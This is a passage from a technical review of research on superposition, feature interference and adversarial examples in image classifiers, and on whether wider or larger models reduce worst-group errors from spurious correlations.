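Rotating all the directions in a network together doesn't change its best attack, because **g** contains only dot products, which rotation preserves. Two networks with the same arrangement of directions therefore have the same weak points, even if their weights differ. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which pieces of evidence tended to appear together in training, then trying attacks made for one network on another trained from a different random seed.

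When all the evidence was independent, 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs whose evidence tended to appear together, 33% did. When the classes formed a circle and neighbors tended to appear together, 98% did. The arrangements also became more similar in that order. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92, respectively.

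The replication produced the same order, but different magnitudes for the two correlated conditions. The mechanism also differed in one detail. Stevinson and colleagues propose that features which often appear together are arranged to interfere as little as possible, but in the replication this held only when there was enough room. In the narrowest networks, paired features moved toward each other and merged onto a shared direction, as Elhage and colleagues had also observed.

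The correlated conditions isolate interference less well. If evidence for one class often accompanies evidence for another, an overlap between the two may help the network during training, in which case the resulting errors are partly feature-reliance errors. Only the condition with independent evidence rules this out.

### Which features does adversarial training remove?

Gorton and Lewis didn't explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the network discards "non-robust" features and therefore needs less superposition to store the rest. The term comes from a theory of adversarial examples and refers to patterns that predict the answer but that a small change to the input can destroy.

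Elimadi used the same network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In the data, Elimadi made a random 30 features robust by multiplying their strengths by 6.0, and the other 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

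Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, which is almost entirely determined by the robust features. Based on the published code for the data, the budget was about 0.9 at the highest sparsity and 1.4 at the lowest. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, and the attack could erase all of them in a typical input with about half its budget, or create false ones. An active robust feature has an average strength of more than 5, so the same budget can change it by a quarter at most.

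The loss also favors the robust features. It compares the network's output with the original input, so copying an altered feature increases the loss. Because errors are squared, a robust feature is (6.0 / 0.2)² = 900 times as important as a non-robust one. Ignoring the 70 weak features is therefore close to the obvious solution. A more informative experiment would vary the 30-to-1 ratio between the strengths to find where the network starts to keep the weak features. Elimadi notes that networks can be sensitive to this ratio.

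Ordinary training kept the weak features at the two highest sparsity levels, so they were large enough to be worth storing. Attacks made them no longer worth storing, which supports part of Elimadi's explanation.

Another of Elimadi's experiments is harder to explain as the removal of non-robust features. All 100 features had the same range of strengths, so none was less robust than the others, but adversarial training still dropped more of them than ordinary training did. The network can therefore reduce superposition even when there is no separate class of non-robust features to discard. Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept. But a feature counts as dropped when its direction vector is shorter than 0.01, and when such a short vector is scaled up for comparison, its direction may be little more than noise. The four sparsity levels tested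 also came from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features, so the experiment doesn't show how general the effect is.

### Worst-case and ordinary inputs

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. The toy classifier with independent evidence supports the claim of sufficiency well. Its data contain no spurious correlations, wrong labels, textures or shapes, yet it still gives wrong answers under attack. These errors become rare or disappear when every class has its own dimension.

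The same networks make very few mistakes on ordinary inputs. In the replication, networks with six classes in two dimensions misclassified 0.2% of ordinary inputs but about half of attacked inputs. Networks with 90 classes in 30 dimensions misclassified 3.4% of ordinary inputs. A network with one dimension per class could solve this task perfectly by adding up the evidence, so interference may have caused some of the errors on ordinary inputs. Incomplete training could also have caused them.

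The attacks were also large relative to the inputs. In the smallest version, nearly every input had a single active number, whose average value was about 0.5, and most attacks had a budget of 0.2.

These experiments show that interference alone can cause errors on inputs chosen to be as harmful as possible. They can't show how often interference causes errors in a classifier that could also learn a shortcut, because the data contained no shortcuts.

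## Adversarial attacks on trained image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a classifier trained on photographs, so researchers can't read the overlaps between features from the weights, as they can in a toy network. They have to infer the overlaps from how attacks behave or from what a sparse autoencoder finds. Photographs also contain many cues that a network can learn to rely on, and one well-known explanation attributes adversarial examples to those cues alone.

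### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks succeed because networks use patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They use "feature" in a broad sense, for any function f(x) that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

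E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change **δ** to every image:

E[min y · f(x + **δ**)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally because it only rewards predicting the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes this account, describes robust features as recognizable edges and color combinations, and non-robust features as noise that means nothing to people.

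The key experiment tests whether attacks contain anything useful:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random.
3. Change the image slightly so that the classifier gives the target class as its answer.
4. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

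The new classifier correctly labeled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. Because the targets were random, the visible content of the pictures was almost no help in predicting the new labels, so the useful information must have come from the small changes.

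Those changes might have made the dog look slightly like a cat. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the target depended on the true class, so that every dog, for example, was relabeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dog features would then label real dogs as cats and fail the test. Accuracy was lower than in the first version, at 43.7% and 64.4%, but still far above chance on CIFAR-10.

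*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a similar result can be obtained without an attack. A network trained on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong also did well on the original test set. Wallace treats the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors, which makes their result less surprising. But the random-target version of their experiment still depends on the perturbations, because random labels on unaltered images would carry no information.

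In this report's terms, this is an account of feature-reliance errors. A fragile feature differs from the grass-and-cow kind of shortcut in that it keeps working on new photographs, including those in the test set, until someone tampers with it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides fragile features into those that respond to small patterns entangled with the patterns behind robust features and those that respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to robust features.

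### Could interference give the same result?

Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference between features could explain how a second network learns to classify real images from relabeled adversarial ones, because an attack that works through interference still activates combinations of features that the first network uses. Suppose an attack pushes the activations toward "cat" by slightly activating many unrelated features. If the second network packs its features in a similar way, the same change pushes its activations toward "cat" too, and it can learn from the relabeled images which activations indicate a cat. But the second network has to learn its features from those images alone, and it isn't obvious why it would pack them in a similar way. If the overlaps were specific to the first network, training on these images should not help the second network recognize real cats.

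Attacks that transfer between networks don't show whether fragile features or superposition causes the errors. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabeled images, and those that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network. This would happen if the networks shared either fragile features or an arrangement of overlaps. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile features aren't the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite another researcher's attacks, which don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn a good classifier. Interference specific to one network would produce attacks like these, but so would other flaws.

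Another of their experiments shows that training data affect robustness. They rebuilt each training image so that it kept mainly what the last layer of a robust network represents. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used a standard network to rebuild the images instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the usual architecture and training method don't by themselves make a network fragile. But a network trained on images with fewer usable patterns also has fewer features to pack, which is close to Elimadi's explanation of why adversarial training reduces superposition.

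Stevinson and colleagues attribute the fragility to how the network arranges its features rather than to the feature itself. In their view, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the class. Testing this requires a trained classifier whose overlaps an experimenter can change.

### Squeezing a vision transformer

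Stevinson and colleagues made such a classifier by adding a narrow layer just before the readout. They trained 12-layer vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The added layer had 2 to 10 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 20 to 100 for CIFAR-100. At the smallest widths, there were five classes per dimension. The readout vectors **w**_c serve as the features, so a sparse autoencoder isn't needed to find them.

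They then attacked the networks, changing each color value by at most 2 steps out of 255, and compared two profiles for every successful attack from a source class s to a target class t. The first is how much the perturbation **δ** pushes up the score of each class c:

a_c = **g**_c · **δ**

where **g**_c is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. The second comes from the readout weights alone and gives the overlap of each class with the direction from source to target:

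r_c = **w**_c · (**w**_t − **w**_s)

If interference shapes the attack, the two profiles should be correlated across classes. The researchers excluded the source and target classes because the profiles would automatically agree on them. In one example, an attack that changed the classifier's prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

The average correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100. It also fell with more dimensions on two other datasets and in replications with a ResNet-50 and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention.

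### How much of the correlation is forced

The bottleneck itself produces part of this correlation. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the bottleneck activations **h** change with the pixels. To first order, the attack moves **h** by **Δ** = J**δ**. The class scores are a linear readout of **h**, so

a_c = **w**_c · **Δ**

Both profiles therefore measure the same ten readout vectors, one along **Δ** and the other along **w**_t − **w**_s. The profiles can differ only as much as these two directions do, and in a plane the directions cannot differ much.

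Suppose the ten readouts have equal lengths and are evenly spaced around a circle. The average absolute overlap would then be 0.61, which is what Stevinson and colleagues measured. If θ is the angle between **Δ** and **w**_t − **w**_s, the correlation is close to cos θ. A successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, so θ must be below 90 degrees. If θ were otherwise random, the average correlation would be

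2/π ≈ 0.64

The attack must also raise the target's score above those of the other eight classes. Each class has the highest score in a wedge of 36 degrees. If the attack turns **h** from one wedge into another without changing its length, θ can't exceed 18 degrees, and the correlation is at least about 0.92 even without the source and target classes. Real attacks change the length of **h**, so the forced value is probably between 0.64 and 0.92. Most of the 0.89, and possibly all of it, follows from putting ten classes in a plane and counting only successful attacks.

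Geometry also explains much of the fall to 0.16. With ten dimensions, the readouts can spread out until every pair has the same overlap of −1/9, and the measured average size of 0.12 is close to that. In the ideal case,

r_c = −1/9 − (−1/9) = 0

for every class other than the source and the target. The weights then predict no pattern, so there is almost nothing for the attack to correlate with.

CIFAR-100 is a better test. The measured correlation was 0.61, whereas a random direction that favors the target would give a correlation below 0.2 in 20 dimensions. The attacks therefore move the activations roughly along **w**_t − **w**_s. But a gradient attack should do that in any network with a linear readout, since this direction raises the target's lead over the source fastest. Crowding adds an effect on the other classes, but those classes don't determine whether the target scores higher than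 the source. Shi and colleagues also point out that the analysis uses the overlaps in the readout and never applies the attack formula to features recovered from earlier layers.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern without a bottleneck by increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation in the network's final representation, which has 384 dimensions. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So a wide layer can in effect be narrow. With ten effective dimensions, the correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.16 for a bottleneck of ten, so weight decay must also change something else about the representation.

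A correlation between profiles also doesn't measure how easy a network is to attack, which Stevinson and colleagues report separately for CIFAR-10. The transformer classified 11.5% of attacked images correctly with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12. They conclude that a general loss of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on clean images rose steeply over the same range while accuracy under attack barely changed. These results are also evidence against crowding in the readout as the main cause, since giving each class its own dimension stopped nearly all attacks in the toy classifier but almost none here. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the two-dimensional network still got about 20% right under attack and the ten-dimensional one about 15%.

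Earlier layers could still have features in superposition, since the bottleneck changed only the end of the network. To examine those layers, researchers need a way to find their features.

### Sparse autoencoders on robust networks

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of the four main stages of several ResNet-18 classifiers. Other researchers had trained these classifiers on ImageNet, one normally and the others against attacks of increasing strength. Some of the SAEs could use only 8, 16 or 32 dictionary items at a time. At each of these limits, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

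Gorton and Lewis take the lower error of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a sign of less superposition. A layer should be harder for an SAE to reconstruct if it contains more features, has more of them active at once, or packs them more tightly. Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of anything else in the network that would lower the SAE's error.

There are other candidates, and one of them follows from their own list. Imagine a layer with 100 dimensions and 100 features, all at right angles, so that there is no superposition at all. In one network each image activates 40 features at equal strength, and in another it activates 10. An SAE that has learned the features perfectly but can use only eight of them recovers

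- 8/40, or 20%, of the squared length of **h** in the first network
- 8/10, or 80%, in the second

The error falls from 80% to 20%, even though neither layer is in superposition. A robust network might also concentrate its variation in a few directions or drop fine detail that an SAE would otherwise have to reproduce. Gorton and Lewis standardized each network's activations, which rules out a simple difference in scale but none of these possibilities. Shi and colleagues also treat untested alternatives as the main limit on this evidence.

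It is also unclear which network they used. They give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which match a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 as its final width. Either the stated widths are wrong or the networks were ResNet-50s. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks would still be valid in either case, as long as they all had the same architecture, but readers cannot use the stated widths to calculate features per dimension.

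Gorton and Lewis also followed the rise in active SAE features under attack through the whole network. The number rose by a factor of about 1.1 after the first layer, 2 after the first block and 1.5 after the second. After the third block it rose by a factor of two to four, depending on the attack. (The last-stage averages given earlier fit that range for the many-step attack but not for the one-step attack.)

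The increase would be expected if attacks work by slightly activating many interfering features, or if they activate many predictive but fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues propose. The SAE may also simply represent unfamiliar inputs less sparsely. Comparing attacked images with images that contain the same amount of random noise would help test this last possibility. Stevinson and colleagues made this comparison in an exploratory study of CLIP, and they also found that most attacks survive being passed through an SAE. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model recovered the right answer for 1% or 2% of attacked images at three of the four layers tested and 11% at the other.

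### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can either raise or lower the number of features, used a different measure. They run many images through an SAE and calculate each dictionary item's share p_i of the total activation. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. If four items have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker items count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons.

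Three hypotheses concern how adversarial training changes the number of effective features. The first is that it reduces the number everywhere, as the superposition account of adversarial examples seems to require. The second is that harder tasks push the change toward a reduction, and the third is that larger networks push it toward an increase.

The results did not support the first hypothesis. On simple image sets of digits and clothing, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100% when the network had to distinguish two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features whatever the task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call the loss of features scarcity and the gain abundance. They suggest that a network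 with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to remove features.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half, left the middle layers about the same, and increased the number in the late layers by a factor of up to four. At a quarter of the normal width, the increase disappeared and the reduction in the early layers was smaller. Across four widths, from a quarter of the normal width to double, wider networks gained more features from adversarial training.

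The direction of this trend is more reliable than its size. Bereska and colleagues express the gain as a slope per unit of attack strength, and this slope approaches 80 in the widest network. Over the strengths they list, from 0 to 0.3, that would mean a rise of 24 times the starting value, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold peak in individual layers. The CIFAR-10 attacks were probably weaker than listed, because ten steps of 2/255 can't change a pixel by more than about 0.08.

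The two regimes are also partly a description of the results. There is no independent measure of how much capacity a task needs, so researchers can't use the theory to predict which regime a new network will fall into. Bereska and colleagues list several patterns that don't fit neatly, such as networks that gain features under mild adversarial training and lose them under stronger training.

### Why the two measures disagree

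One SAE measure suggests that robust networks have less superposition, and the other suggests that they sometimes have more. Both can be right about what they measure, because reconstruction error depends on how many features are active in one image and F depends on how evenly the network uses its features over the whole dataset. Suppose an ordinary network has 50 features and activates 20 per image, while a robust one has 200 and activates 10, with equal strengths and no overlaps:

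| | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Effective features, F | 50 | 200 |
| Error of an SAE that uses eight items | 60% | 20% |

The robust network has four times as many effective features (F) and a third of the reconstruction error. Neither number measures how much the features overlap, which is what matters for interference. A fourfold rise in F also doesn't establish that a layer is in superposition, since F could have started well below the number of neurons.

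The SAEs also differed. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet networks, dictionaries eight times as wide as the layer, and standardized activations. Bereska and colleagues used CIFAR-10, dictionaries four times as wide and a fixed penalty of λ = 0.1 on total activation, and they list no standardization among their settings. A fixed penalty makes the count sensitive to scale. For a single feature of strength s, the SAE chooses the activation f that minimizes

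(s − f)² + λf

which gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ at 0.1, a feature of strength 0.04 disappears from the count. If adversarial training tripled all the activations, the same feature would have a strength of 0.12 and would reappear, although the network had gained nothing. Whether this happened in the ResNet-18 is unknown, but training the SAEs again on standardized activations would be an easy check.

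The early layers lost effective features, as Gorton and Lewis would predict, so the disagreement concerns only the late layers, which are closest to the class scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions are connected with vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody yet knows how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

### Do the findings apply to unaltered images?

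Studies of attacks rarely report how crowding affects ordinary errors, but Stevinson and colleagues give their networks' accuracy on clean test images. The table compares the networks with the narrowest and widest bottlenecks.

| Network | Classes | Dimensions | Average overlap | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 10 | 2 | 0.61 | 58.7% |
| Vision transformer | 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 89.3% |
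| ResNet-50 | 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 97.2% |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 66.3% |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 100 | 0.06 | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 83.2% |

Interference alone can't explain why the transformer's error rate rose from 10.7% to 41.3% in the first two rows, when ten classes were compressed into two dimensions. The ResNet-50 had the same overlaps but an error rate of only 5.5%. Ten wedges in a plane can separate ten classes perfectly if the earlier layers send each image to the right wedge, which may have been harder for the transformer to learn. A ResNet-50's accuracy also fell, from 89.0% to 67.1%, on STL-10, a dataset with only 5,000 labeled training images.

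The ResNet-50's error rate on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled, from 2.8% to 5.5%, and interference may have contributed to the increase. On CIFAR-100, putting five classes in each dimension made no measurable difference.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 transformers on images with blur, noise, weather effects and other common corruptions. Accuracy was 50.2% with two dimensions and 77.2% with ten, and both networks kept about 87% of their accuracy on clean images. Crowding the readout therefore did little to make the network more sensitive to corruptions that weren't designed to fool it.

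Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary confusion can also cause overlap, because the readouts of two classes end up close together when the network already has trouble telling them apart. In networks trained only on CIFAR-10, the readout for "cat" lay closer to "dog" than to less similar classes, and such patterns were consistent across random seeds. When the researchers started from a transformer trained on millions of other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, the readouts were about equally spaced, and their order varied from seed to seed.

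The account based on fragile features relates more directly to ordinary images, because these features are by definition useful for classifying them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing fragile features from the training data made networks harder to attack but also less accurate on natural photographs. A feature that attackers can exploit may therefore prevent more errors on ordinary images than it causes.

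## Whether wider models make fewer such errors

If interference errors come from a shortage of dimensions, a wider network, which has more neurons per layer, should make fewer of them. Shortcut errors should fall less, because waterbirds usually appear with water in the training data whatever the network's width. Training the same classifier at several widths would test this by showing which errors disappear. The closest existing studies measure how model size affects worst-group error.

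### Wider networks that did worse

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained a small network, ResNet-10, to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, and varied its width by a factor of 96. They used a reweighted loss, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the training data. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images, so each image of a blond man had a weight of about 117. An image from a group that made up half the data would have a weight of 2.

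The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. As width increased, this figure rose to over 60%, although average test error fell. The wide networks made no errors on their training images, while the narrowest misclassified 12.4% of those in its worst group.

In the Waterbirds experiment, the researchers passed each picture through a frozen ResNet-18, multiplied the activations by a random matrix, applied ReLU, and trained only a readout on the result. "Width" here means the number of random projections, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 projections. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. The frozen network's features and their overlaps stayed the same at every width, so changes in how it packed its features can't explain the increase.

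Sagawa and colleagues propose that wide models learn the misleading cue and memorize the exceptions. They tested this on synthetic data with 3,000 training examples. Each example had 100 noisy measurements of the correct label and 100 much cleaner measurements of a misleading cue, which matched the label in 90% of cases. A rough calculation shows why the cue is attractive:

- A model that uses only the cue is wrong on the 10% of examples where it doesn't match, so it has to memorize about 300 of them.
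- A model that uses only the true signal averages 100 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 10 around +1 or −1. The average has a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is wrong about 16% of the time, which leaves about 480 examples to memorize.

If training tends to find the solution that requires less memorization, a model large enough to memorize should use a cue that usually matches the label. If the cue matches only half the time, relying on it leaves 1,500 exceptions to memorize, and using the true signal requires less memorization. The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. With a 90% match, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models leveled off at around 55%. When the groups were balanced or the cue was replaced with noise, the largest models did best.

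A small model can't memorize all the exceptions, and reweighting increases the penalty for getting each one wrong, so the model has to use the true signal. Reweighting doesn't have this effect in a large model. In the linear version that the researchers analyzed, a model that can fit every example ends up with the same decision boundary whatever the weights.

In the same analysis, large models memorize an example through random noise in the input. In a high-dimensional space, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so memorizing one barely affects the others. Extra dimensions therefore reduce interference between memorized examples, which makes it easier for a model to keep the shortcut. This complicates the width test, because less interference can go with more worst-group errors.

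The trend reversed when Sagawa and colleagues discarded images until all four groups were the same size. Larger models then had lower worst-group error on both datasets. Only 3.4% of CelebA's training images remained, but a wide network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. The networks were wide enough in both cases, so the high error before the images were discarded came from the link between hair color and gender in the data and from how training responded to it.

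### Larger models that did no worse

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss and ignores groups. They varied the width and depth of several architectures, starting some networks from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet.

Networks trained from scratch had about the same worst-group error at every size. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds, where replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. Size made no significant difference on two CelebA tasks.

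The ResNet-152 result concerns depth. For width, Pham and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-18 at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its standard width, but none wider. When the models were trained from scratch, the results changed little with width, which fits the prediction that extra width doesn't remove a shortcut. But even the narrowest version had far more dimensions than its two classes needed, so there may have been little interference to remove from the readout.

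### Objective, pretraining and data

These results conflict less than they seem to. Sagawa and colleagues found that small models had a much lower worst-group error than large ones when trained with reweighting, but not with ordinary training, where the error was above 50% at every width on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Strong regularization, which keeps a large model from fitting the training data perfectly, also reduced the harm from larger size, though the best CelebA result still came from a small network.

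Pretraining matters because a larger network trained on ImageNet may recognize birds better from the start. That would lower worst-group error on Waterbirds without any change in interference. ImageNet pretraining may help less with hair color.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of model size also depends on class balancing. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.71 non-blond people for every blond one. With a suitable method of balancing the classes, larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12% among models that fitted their training data perfectly. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

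The right way to balance the classes depended on which group was rare. Discarding non-blond images helped on CelebA because it kept every blond man and raised their share of the data from 0.9% to about 2.9%. Discarding landbirds hurt on Waterbirds because it removed many of the few landbirds on water. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, increasing model size helped more on Waterbirds than in the original experiments. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every model size but didn't change the trend across sizes.

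The amount of data can also decide which cue a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, with a total cost of

(bits to describe the rule) + (bits to correct the rule's predictions on the data)

Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per image to correct its errors, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.2 bits per image. The background rule needs fewer bits in total up to 3,000 images, and the shape rule needs fewer after that. In a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. But more data can also lead networks to learn a complicated, unreliable cue, so Kasetty and colleagues identify cases in which limiting the data helps.

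If an easy cue always predicts the correct label, more training data will not favor a harder feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images of this kind, which paired digits with cars or trucks, and the networks used only the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which larger networks also used only the easy cue. In the 2026 work, however, the strongest components of the weights of networks trained on the digit and vehicle images still contained information about the vehicle.

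Theoretical results on model size are also mixed. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves that increasing size always reduces minority-group error in one model with random nonlinear features. In a purely linear model, increasing size can raise that error. The paper's groups differ in how the inputs relate to the answer, with no separate misleading cue, so the result doesn't directly contradict the memorization account. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives minority-group errors that peak at particular model sizes, and gaps between groups that can persist as models grow. A comparison of only two widths could therefore show improvement or harm, depending on the widths chosen.

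### Evidence from newer models

In the largest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were tested on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows an urban or country type of car. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong type. The models classified the images without further training, by comparing them with short descriptions.

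The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that larger always goes with better and 0 means no relationship.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also formed 11 groups of models that differed only in the size of the image network. They compared all 26 pairs within these groups. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was an average of 4.2 points lower.

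That average is weak evidence of harm. The larger model did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, and the results varied widely. In one group of four models, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as size increased. The pattern is clearer when only the smallest and largest models in each group are compared. Accuracy fell in all five groups trained on WebLI, a dataset of image-text pairs from Google. In the other six groups, it rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell by 45.6 points in one. The effect of size may therefore depend on the training data, as in the smaller experiments.

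The evidence for curated data is also mixed. Models trained on one curated dataset, DFNDR-2B, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but DFNDR-2B was developed for the MobileCLIP2 model family, so architecture may explain some of it. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset of similar size, averaged only 49.7%.

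*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 124 misleading patterns found in realistic pictures. Even the strongest models of the time often relied on them. Training on synthetic examples helped with new patterns but lowered overall performance. So greater scale and general ability have not reliably removed shortcuts. But none of these studies measured overlaps between features, so they don't show whether scale removed interference errors.

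### Why width is an impure test

A wider network may store more features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy network that compresses and recovers a list of features. When superposition was strong, the squared overlap between well-represented features fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width. The number of well-represented features grew roughly as m²/2 until there were no more features to store. Doubling the width could therefore quadruple the number of these features and double the number per dimension.

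This doesn't necessarily mean more interference on ordinary images, where only the active features matter. If k other features are active at strength 1 and their directions are close to random, the typical interference in one reading is about

√(k/m)

An attacker can use all n stored features. The largest change in a reading is about √(1 + n/m) times the length of the attack, by the formula given earlier for the toy network. The table gives an invented example.

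| | Width m | Stored features n | Active features k | Typical interference | Largest change per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 512 | 5,120 | 20 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Wide, same features | 1,024 | 5,120 | 20 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Wide, four times the features | 1,024 | 20,480 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| Wide, with twice as many active too | 1,024 | 20,480 | 40 | 0.20 | 4.6 |

In the third row, extra width makes ordinary interference weaker but attacks stronger, so comparing narrow and wide networks under attack can't replace comparing them on ordinary images. In the last row, typical interference is as high in the wide network as in the narrow one, so a researcher who looked only at errors on ordinary images might wrongly conclude that interference hadn't caused them.

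Liu and colleagues found that the toy network's loss was roughly proportional to the number of active features and inversely proportional to the network's width, m. In four families of language models, they found that the squared overlaps between the vectors used to score words fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as about 1/m^0.91. These results make it plausible that extra width reduces interference in trained networks. But they didn't test image classifiers, and average loss doesn't show which errors extra width would correct.

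A layer may also use fewer dimensions than its width suggests. As training continues, the activations for all images of one class can move toward the same point. This effect is called neural collapse, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) discusses it in connection with spurious correlations. If the collapse is complete, the activations in a two-class network occupy only two points, which lie on a line, so doubling the layer's width adds no useful dimensions.

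Larger models also don't seem to represent features more cleanly in single neurons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, considered the hypothesis that larger models need less superposition, which would make their neurons easier to understand. People saw images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time across nine models, including a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. They were no more accurate on any of the newer models than on InceptionV1.

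This is weak evidence that superposition stayed the same, because neurons can respond to several features without interference. The scores are also hard to compare between models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the models, replacing the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones. Guessing would have given 50%, but people scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. Subtracting these baselines reverses the ranking of the two models.

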